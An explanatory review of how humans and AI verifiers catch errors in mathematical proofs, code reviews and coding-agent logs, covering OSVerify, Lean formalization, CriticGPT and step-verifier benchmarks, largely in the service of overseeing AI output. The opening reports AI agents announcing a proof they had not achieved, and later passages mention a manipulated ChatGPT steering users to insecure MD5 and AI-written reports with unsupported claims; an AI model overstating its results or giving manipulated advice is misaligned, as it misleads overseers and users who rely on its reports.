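On the first attempt, the AI agents announced that they had proved the conjecture, but the mathematicians saw that the agents had proved only a weaker statement, that the factor divides another number attached to the curve. A reader could have found every step valid and still been wrong to accept the announcement.

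After the agents had produced a full proof, Chi ran twelve separate checks on it with two leading models, and none of the checks reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found the false claim that a certain series always has rational coefficients, even when the curve is defined over the *p*-adic numbers, a larger number system. The claim affected three places in the proof, and OSVerify suggested a fix for them. Nie and colleagues add that human reviewers had also missed the mistake.

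Twelve checks reported no errors, but all missed the same mistake. If each check had an independent 50% chance of catching it, all twelve would miss it about once in 4,000 tries. Even at a 20% chance each, all twelve would miss it only about 7% of the time. Either this mistake was very hard for the models to find, or they tended to overlook the same things. In both cases, repeating the same kind of check adds less assurance than would be expected from the number of checks.

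The earlier model succeeded where newer ones had failed, so OSVerify's search method probably helped, but one draft is too little evidence to show how much. Liu is one of OSVerify's developers, and developers are more likely to publicize their tool's successes than the errors it misses.

Another of Liu's examples had more serious errors. A manuscript on a conjecture in representation theory had passed an AI review before OSVerify found a major error in it. After a model repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof again.

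### What people still have to read

A formal proof can remove the need for people to check every line. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the permitted rules. It checks every step in the same way, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. Klowden and Tao estimate that translating an ordinary proof into this form takes five to ten times as long as writing the original, but AI models can now do much of the work. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system for checking statistics papers in Lean, gives an example in which rechecking a corrected lemma took 17 minutes and cost $5.06.

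The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. Liu reports that it was about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, not a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent computer checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

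Nobody could have refereed that text in the usual way. Reading it once at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work. Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but reading that version at the same pace would still take more than 200 hours.

People do need to read the statement of the theorem. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A mathematician can compare Mathlib's statement with a textbook in minutes, but must also check the definitions, including that of the zeta function. If someone accidentally defined "prime number" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept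 a proof that every prime is even.

A reader must also check which axioms the proof assumes and whether any part is marked as unproved, though software can list both. For OpenAI's ten August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of a 249-page manuscript.

The formal statement can differ from the theorem in the paper, and both can differ from what the authors announce. Liu gives the example of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow. It came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully expressed the mathematical one. Relying on an AI-written summary instead of reading the statement is also risky. In every run of *KAPPA*, the draft report contained errors, including claims that the system's own records did not support, and a separate fact-checking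 step had to find them.

Even experts make mistakes when they compare short statements. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand and reviewed them in depth, but the AI audit still found mistakes in 11 of their translations (22%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 35%). FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026. Reading a statement is far less work than reading millions of lines of proof, but it needs the same care and preferably more than one reader.

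For much of current research, mathematicians can't yet rely on Lean instead of reading the proof. Browning and colleagues judged 74 of the 207 *Annals* papers to be in the two categories hardest to state in Lean, and formalized none of the 74. Mathlib still lacks basic definitions in several fields, so referees in those fields still have to read the proofs.

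## Finding defects in code

Researchers can measure what share of the defects in a program programmers catch in review by planting the defects and counting how many the programmers report. They can't measure this share for refereed proofs. Code also resembles a long reasoning trace, because a line can depend on a value set far above it. But the programs in these experiments are seldom longer than a few hundred lines.

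### How many defects one reader finds

In formal code inspections, which date from the 1970s, several people read the same code and then met to pool the defects they had found. Advocates claimed that inspections caught between 50% and 90% of defects, and a later literature review put the average at 57% for code and design documents. These figures are for whole inspections, so one person probably finds fewer. A company's own records also tend to overstate the share of defects its reviewers catch, because the company knows only about the defects that someone eventually finds.

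Reviewers seem to find most defects while reading alone, before the inspection meeting. In 50 design inspections at one company, they first discovered only about 5% of the defects at the meeting. In an industrial experiment, adding reviewers did not always increase the number of defects found, and the reviewers' expertise mattered far more than how the company organized the inspection.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer figures for individuals, from a controlled experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers asked them to review as they normally would and did not mention the two planted defects. In one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. In another, a missing "break" statement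 made the program multiply the charge for UK deliveries by 1.27 and then double it.

Of the 106 reviewers, 52 found the discount error, 50 found the missing "break" and 30 found neither. The first two counts include 26 people who found both. The true detection rates may be lower, because the researchers excluded people who quit and people who both spent less than ten minutes and wrote no remarks.

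### A defect in the last file

The researchers randomly assigned people to see one defective file first and the other last, or the reverse.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both defects combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

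The odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when it was in the last file rather than the first (p = 0.011). For the missing "break", the difference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.35), and Fregnan and colleagues conclude that position affected only one of the defects. But the two effects don't differ significantly from each other (p ≈ 0.25). Everyone had one defect in the first file and one in the last, so the results can be combined. Of the 50 people who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last, which would be unlikely if position made no difference (p ≈ 0.01).

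The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so people probably read the last one less closely. About three-quarters were unaware of the effect, saying that a file's position had not influenced whether they found a defect. The five files together had at most about 300 lines. In a trace of thousands of tokens, a late error could be even easier to miss, particularly if attention also declines over time.

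The same researchers found a similar pattern in 219,476 pull requests from real projects. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code. The later a file appeared in a pull request, the fewer comments it received, even after allowing for its size. However, comments are only a rough guide to defects found, and the file order was not randomly assigned.

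### Reading speed and the amount of code

Many companies advise reviewers to read slowly and keep changes small. The evidence for keeping changes small is mostly observational. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of file order, cites earlier findings that reviews of larger pull requests are less effective. Larger changes may also be more complicated or more urgent, so size may not be the only cause.

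The evidence on reading speed is harder to interpret. In the five-file experiment, people who took longer were no more likely to find either defect. However, the researchers had not told anyone how fast to read, and a slow reader may be careful or may be struggling. If reviewers in company records find fewer defects per line when they read quickly, they may be missing more, or the code may have fewer to find. An experiment would have to assign reading times to determine whether speed affects how many defects people find.

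The amount of code also matters when a defect involves several places, because the reader has to keep them in mind. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which people with greater working memory were better at finding such defects, while working memory was only weakly related to finding the others. A reader following a wrong value through a long trace faces the same difficulty.

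### CriticGPT in 2024

By 2024, OpenAI relied on paid contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers, and its researchers expected that people would soon be unable to judge them reliably without help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write objections to model-written code. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. The answers were short, averaging roughly 300 to 400 tokens in the training data.

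The researchers used two collections of bugs. For the first, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. Each contractor explained the bug and checked that a model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. The second collection contained natural bugs, taken from answers that a contractor had already rated poorly because of a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe. They were also harder for people to spot, partly because a person had already caught each natural bug once.

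One of the paper's examples shows how small a serious bug can be. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", so it would also have accepted a file in "/safedir2". CriticGPT flagged this bug, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, which is not a real fault because the request hadn't mentioned writing.

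CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, even though contractors had selected those bugs partly for being hard for a model to find. Judges who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

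Contractors working alone reported the fewest invented problems and trivial complaints, and the models reported the most. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented problems than it did, but more than contractors without help. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out bad objections.

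Another result suggests that contractors had missed many problems in ChatGPT's training data, most of which was not code. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT objected and a second contractor saw the objection, the second contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers to which CriticGPT had objected.

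CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors judge harder code. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from a pair of competition programs and could not run either one. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, with or without a critic. CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about today's critics. Its results for people are less dated, and show that experienced programmers missed bugs in very short programs after nearly an hour's work.

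### Programmers checking AI output since then

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how starting from an automatic review affects human reviewers. In the experiment, 29 programmers carried out 72 reviews of 12 programs, which were 75 to 528 lines long and contained 48 planted issues in total. The researchers asked each person to review three programs: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted issue. The GPT-4 review helped people find more minor issues, but it did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. Reviewers kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the places it pointed to. An incomplete list of errors could therefore draw a reader away from the errors it leaves out.

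Reliance of this kind may be common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers had used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Warnings may do little to reduce this reliance. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an outdated and insecure hashing method, to 76 people. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame their reliance on its advice.

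Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code seems to change how they look at it more than what they decide. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed files of about 77 lines. The reviewers looked longer at code with an AI label, up to 60% longer when it was complex, although humans had written all of it. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score whether the reviewers found them.

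*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while an AI label had no clear effect.

### Twice the load and a stable revert rate

Controlled experiments give reviewers a fixed task, but at work the amount of code can grow faster than the time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026 the company had met this goal. Total pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

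| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 changed lines. An approval without comment doesn't show what the reviewer checked. They may have skimmed the code or read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

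In open-source AI projects, there is a smaller difference between how often people review AI-written code and how often they review other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and that the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

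At the company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A revert happens only if someone notices a defect and decides to remove the whole change. Programmers can also keep the change and repair it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The researchers had no records linking each fix to the code it repaired, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old or new defects.

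Even a perfect count of reverts would not show how many errors reviewers caught. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a defect, reviewers catch five, and the company later reverts one of the five they miss. Better tools then reduce the defects to six, but hurried reviewers catch only one. Reviewers still miss five defects and the company still reverts one change, so the revert rate stays the same, although the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 50% to 17%.

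### Running the code instead of reading it

A reviewer can find out that a program is wrong by running it, without following every line. Anyone who ran the discount function for a customer at level 2 would get 0% instead of the 10% in its documentation. They could then print the intermediate values to see where the calculation went wrong. Most mathematical proofs can't be checked this way unless someone first translates them into a language like Lean. A wrong argument also matters less in code. Users may not care that a program's author reasoned badly if it does what they need, but a proof with a bad argument has failed even if the theorem is true.

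Among the early adopters of AI coding tools in *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), ten relied on reading the code, ten on checking its output, and seven on manual tests. Reading can find defects faster than testing. IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast* cites figures published in 1987 from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, where inspection found about 3.3 defects an hour and testing found 1.8. These figures are decades old and come from one organization, and automated tests now take far less human effort.

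Running code reveals a defect only if someone chooses an input that triggers it. The function that was supposed to protect "/safedir" would pass a test with a file inside that folder and another with a file in "/home". Only a path such as "/safedir2/notes" would expose the bug, and a person who thinks of that test has nearly found the bug. This may be one reason OpenAI's contractors missed so many bugs even though they could run the code. Having a model write the tests doesn't solve the problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that tests written by models can run and pass but still reveal faults less well than tests written by people.

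The person running the code must also know what the right output is. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests of AI reviewers on planted bugs. The reviewers caught all the textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early. When the code broke an unstated professional convention, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. One function divided an annual insurance premium by 365, although the industry convention is to use the actual number of days. Its output looks reasonable, so a human reviewer who doesn't know the convention could run it many times without noticing the error.

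Programmers seem to know that passing tests is not enough. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 55% said their own reasoning through critical cases was sufficient evidence for approving AI-written changes, compared with 29% for human-written ones. They said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written code but gave higher priority to running it themselves. People may check less at work than they report in a survey.

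### Reading a coding agent's log

A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) describes one such agent that shows its users a running list of its searches, commands and edits, followed by an explanation of the change. This log records the agent's actions but may leave out most of the reasoning behind them.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from agent logs. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People answered 76% correctly with the ordinary log and 95% with a diagram of the steps. They took 100 seconds per question with the log and 44 with the diagram. These accuracy figures don't measure how often someone reading a whole log would locate an error, because they average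 questions about errors with questions about comprehension, and multiple-choice options narrow the search.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often one person found mistakes in an agent's runs. The annotator, who had a software background, read 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones without knowing which were which. The agent's runs averaged about 61 steps. The annotator found a mistake in 23 of the 30 failed runs (77%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 88%) and reported a mistake in one of the 10 successful runs. Results from one reader can't show how well programmers do in general.

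Shen and colleagues could also test where each run went wrong, because an agent can be restarted. They restored the agent's files and messages to their state after a given step, let it continue several times and counted how often it succeeded. If it succeeded in 60% of restarts from before a step and 10% from after it, that step was the main cause of the failure. Of the 23 steps the annotator chose, only two were where the chance of success dropped most, and 18 came later. The annotator may have chosen the steps where the failures became visible.

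The figure of two in 23 does not measure how often the annotator correctly found the first error. The annotator had to name the first mistake, but a real mistake need not lower the agent's chances if the agent usually recovers from it. For most runs, the researchers also had not confirmed the exact position of the largest drop with their full number of restarts.

Experts also disagree about where agents go wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 110 coding runs. In 24 runs, no two of them chose the same critical step, so the researchers dropped those runs. *CodeTracer* (2026) gave its annotators the correct solution and let them run the code while they worked backwards from the failing test. They agreed fairly well on the critical step (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

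Much less is known about how people check the reasoning a model writes before its code. Shen and colleagues turned off the agent's thinking mode, so the annotator had no separate reasoning trace to read. DeltaBench includes programming traces, but its experts produced the reference labels and were not themselves tested. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) used formal tools rather than people to check a model's reasoning about code, and the tools caught six of eight wrong judgements about whether two programs were equivalent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists records of a model's rationale among the kinds of evidence that researchers still need to evaluate for their value to reviewers.

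As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often programmers find errors in a model's reasoning about code, or whether reading that reasoning helps them find defects in the code itself. It might help most with assumptions that the code leaves unstated. For example, a model might write "assume 365 days in a year" in its trace, an assumption that a reviewer could easily overlook in code that simply divides by 365. But the trace may be many times longer than the code, and the reviewer would have to find that line in it.

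## How automated step verifiers locate errors

A step verifier is an automated system that judges the individual steps of a solution. Most step verifiers are language models, so they can read a whole research paper in minutes and reread it as often as the budget allows. A verifier's test score depends heavily on how readily it marks steps as wrong and on whether the test counts false alarms.

### Scores of late-2026 models

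Claude Opus 5.5 identified the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions from ProcessBench, according to *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026). It came within one step of the error in 94 of them, and it accepted 97 of 100 sound solutions. All 200 solutions were short and came from the grade-school and competition parts of ProcessBench, which are easier than its olympiad-level parts.

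Research papers are a harder test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, introduces MathErrataBench, a set of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most of the issues come from corrections that authors made in later versions. A model reads the full source of a paper and lists each issue with its location. A second model then checks which known issues are on the list.

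| Model | Known issues found | Serious issues found | Papers with every known issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |

A serious issue is one that needs an essentially new proof to repair or makes the paper lose a major part of its result. GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues. However, extra reports don't affect the score, and GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 issues per paper, while the other models listed 2 to 7. Its roughly 3,000 reports matched only 555 known issues. The rest could be false alarms or real issues that nobody had recorded. The table may also overstate GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1, because they ran at medium effort and GPT-6 Astra ran at its maximum.

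*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a similar 2025 test with 91 errors from 83 published papers. No model scored above about 21%. The two tests use different papers, errors and scoring, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of progress.

### Process reward models

A process reward model gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. To find the first error, software reports the first step that scores below a threshold.

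For the cosine solution from ProcessBench, whose third step uses a false identity, a verifier might score the four steps 0.98, 0.94, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, it would correctly flag step 3 as the first error. With a threshold of 0.95, it would flag step 2, which is correct, and with a threshold of 0.2, it would accept the whole solution. Developers can tune the threshold on solutions with known errors, but the best value for one collection may be wrong for another.

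Experts can label the steps used for training, but many developers generate the labels automatically. Software takes a solution up to a certain step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the model reaches the known answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that process reward models therefore measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A false step can get a high score if the model usually corrects it later, and a sound step can get a low score if the problem is very hard. The method also needs a known final answer, which many proofs don't have.

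Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading open process reward model, scored 78.3 (balanced F1) for identifying the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Its training may explain part of the drop, because its training labels combined the automatic method with a language model's judgements, and 78.5% of the Hard2Verify solutions answer open-ended questions. But the drop may also reflect Hard2Verify's use of proofs by stronger models and a stricter standard of justification.

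### Critics

A critic is a language model that checks a solution in writing. It receives the problem and the numbered steps, explains any objections, and ends with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. A person can then check its explanation, which isn't possible when a verifier gives only a score.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics and process reward models on Hard2Verify in October 2025. GPT-5 was the best at identifying the first error, with a balanced accuracy of 70.6%. No late-2026 model appears to have a published first-error score on Hard2Verify.

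The weaker critics accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy and balanced F1 on single steps imply that it accepted about 98% of sound steps but rejected only 14% of wrong ones.

Kong and colleagues tested eleven newer models on the 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs in AdvancedMathBench. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives d′, which is calculated from the first two columns and measures how well a model distinguishes flawed proofs from sound ones.

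| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 1.4 |

GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but it also rejected about six times as many sound ones. Their d′ values are nearly equal, so the two models differed mainly in how readily they rejected proofs. On single steps in Hard2Verify, by contrast, d′ is about 2.4 for GPT-5 and 1.0 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-5 was better at telling wrong steps from sound ones.

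A critic can correctly reject a flawed proof without finding the error. For about a quarter of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected, its explanation did not match the experts' analysis closely enough to be counted as correct. When the explanation must also be correct, the best balanced F1 is only 65.1, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Wu and colleagues measured the gap between detecting an error and locating it. They tested verifiers on ProcessBench and on OPV-Bench, their own collection of condensed traces with about seven steps each. The table shows the verifiers' accuracy on flawed and sound solutions combined, using the most common verdict from eight runs. OPV-32B is the verifier they trained.

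| Verifier | ProcessBench, exact step | ProcessBench, any error | OPV-Bench, exact step | OPV-Bench, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.7% | 96.2% | 57.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.7% | 91.2% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| OPV-32B | 80.9% | 95.8% | 71.9% | 83.1% |

Even these 2025 models correctly judged nearly all ProcessBench solutions as a whole, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish strong verifiers by detection alone. OPV-32B did best on OPV-Bench, but it had an advantage there because it was trained on labels from the same project.

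### Repeated checking

A language model can give different verdicts on the same proof each time it runs. One way to use this is to run the verifier several times and reject the proof if any run objects. If each run has probability *c* of catching the error in a flawed proof and probability *f* of objecting to a sound proof, and the runs are independent, then *k* runs will

- catch the error with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*
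- reject a sound proof with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The table uses *f* = 5% and two cases in which a single run catches half the errors on average. In the first case, every error has a 50% chance of being caught. In the second, half the errors have a 95% chance and the other half have a 5% chance.

| Runs | Caught, equally hard errors | Caught, half easy and half hard | Sound proofs rejected |
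|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 55% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% | 19% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 67% | 34% |

Running the verifier more times can only add to the steps it flags, so it catches more errors but also flags more correct steps. How much the extra runs help depends on whether the verifier misses errors at random or keeps missing the same ones.

Repeated runs of a real verifier are far from independent. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier and tested it on 94 proofs. Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the passes had been independent and every proof equally hard, the verifier would have rejected nearly all the flawed proofs but accepted only 19% of the sound ones. The passes evidently tended to make the same mistakes, which limited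 both the benefit and the harm of requiring them all to accept.

Majority voting is more cautious, but it tends to discard errors that only a few runs notice. If each of nine independent runs has a 30% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 10% of the time, while at least one run will catch it 96% of the time. Pandit and colleagues found that majority voting over 4 to 16 quick runs of gpt-oss-20b hardly improved the model's verdicts on steps. Letting the model reason for longer in a single run helped much more, raising its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9.

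A verifier can also check each objection before counting it. If a second check dismissed nine out of ten false objections, the false-alarm rate per run in the table would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and eight runs would reject only 4% of sound proofs. OSVerify, the tool that found mistakes in OpenAI's preprints, works this way. Nie and colleagues compared it with other methods on Hard2Verify, with every method using gpt-oss-120b and allowed to reject at most 5% of sound solutions. A single judgement rejected 54% of the flawed solutions, voting rejected 69% and OSVerify rejected 85%. On a set of research-level proofs, OSVerify rejected 58% of the flawed ones. These figures measure how often the methods rejected flawed solutions, not how often they located the error.

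### Pseudo-formalization

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, describe a method that rewrites a proof before checking it. The result is still in ordinary language, but it has the structure of a formal proof:

1. A model divides the proof into blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It also records which blocks rely on which others. An optional extra pass compares the rewritten proof with the original and repairs any differences.
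2. The model checks each block separately. It assumes that the conclusions of earlier blocks are true, but the block must show that the premises of those conclusions hold before using them.
3. Another call to the model collects the objections, drops those that are too minor for the chosen standard, and matches the rest to places in the original proof.
4. The whole process can run several times, with one remaining objection enough to reject the proof.

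In a solution to an olympiad problem, one block showed that a set *S* could not contain both a number and its negative. A later block treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in *S* had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The verifier caught the mismatch in the rewritten proof, where the earlier conclusion appears next to the argument that misuses it. A reader of the original text would have had to remember exactly what the earlier result said.

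On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, with or without the rewriting, but with the rewriting it flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on 100 arXiv papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. The rewriting improved results on every measure, but eight runs still missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

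A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then checked 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. A single run found 66% of the errors with rewriting and 54% without it. Extra runs raised the share found with rewriting to 71% but barely changed the share found without it. This is encouraging, but the single-run difference is only about three of the 24 errors.

The rewriting can also introduce mistakes. If the model fills a gap while dividing up the proof, every block may be valid even though the original proof isn't. Blocks also help only if the division isolates the faulty claim. In Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, each colour swap was valid on its own, so to catch the error, a verifier would have needed a separate block for the claim that both swaps could be made together.

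### Real errors missing from the labels

Barkallah and colleagues could count a verifier's report of an error in an arXiv paper as correct only if the paper's authors had disclosed that error, so the measured precision (the share of reports that are correct) can be too low. Suppose a paper has four real errors and its authors disclosed one. A verifier reports that error, two of the others and one false alarm. Its true precision is 75%, but its measured precision is 25%.

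The measured precision is therefore a lower limit, because real errors that nobody has labelled count as false alarms. Every extra run can lower the figure further by finding more of them. Recall, the share of known errors found, covers only the errors that authors noticed and chose to mention. A verifier that found the other three errors but missed the disclosed one would score zero on both measures.

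Experts have to check the unmatched reports to find out whether they are real errors. Bianchi and colleagues had experts check an AI checker's reports on machine-learning papers, and the experts confirmed 83%. That rate may not hold for pure mathematics, but it shows that a report missing from an answer key is not necessarily a false alarm. On the 16 refereed proofs, GPT-5.5's precision with rewriting was 77%, which could also be too low because it was calculated as if the referees' lists were complete.

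### Checking small steps in Lean

A single numbered step in a proof may contain a substitution, a new claim and a change of goal. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides such steps into smaller moves. For each move, the system records what has been proved so far and what remains to be proved. It looks for suspicious moves, turns them into precise claims, and checks some of them with a calculator program or in Lean.

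A formal check can succeed and still miss the flaw. Suppose a proof goes from *a* to *b* to *c*, and the step from *a* to *b* is wrong. Lean might accept a direct proof that *a* implies *c*, which doesn't check the faulty step. A model can also mistranslate a claim, for example by adding a condition, and then prove the altered version. FaithSieve therefore scores how closely each Lean statement matches the original claim and ignores the result if the match is poor.

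On 350 olympiad-style proofs, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right verdict 72.3% of the time when it judged the proofs directly. For a flawed proof, this meant identifying the first wrong step. FaithSieve, using the same model, reached 81.4%. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 75.0% and 84.5%.

The system's olympiad score fell to 60.9% without the small moves, well below that of direct judging, and to 70.9% without the filter for mistranslated claims. Formal checking was therefore worse than no formal checking when it tested the wrong claim. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote all the proofs, so their errors may be easier to find than those of current models.

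### What verifiers miss

Mistakes by stronger models are harder for verifiers to find. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to catch. This may be because stronger models' proofs look more polished, because their mistakes are subtler, or both. Nobody in these studies gave a verifier the same error in polished and unpolished wording, so the effect of polish alone is unknown.

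Verifiers can be too lenient or too strict about missing justification. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the two gaps from Hard2Verify described earlier, the equality shown for only one input and the missing range of values. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as a real gap. A stricter prompt might fix the leniency but cause more valid proofs to be rejected.

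On MathErrataBench, the eleven models found on average 53% of the broken proof steps, 44% of the missing or violated conditions, and 35% of the places where the text claimed more than the mathematics supported. The only direct comparison with people is on short moral arguments, where both people and the model missed omissions most often.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model, and no single prompt is best for every model. In the Hard2Verify tests, asking for a verdict on every step instead of only the number of the first wrong one raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy at finding the first error from 52.5% to 66.1%, and GPT-5's from 70.6% to 76.7%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a model inspect each one more closely. But the same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's balanced F1 from 45.2 to 33.6.

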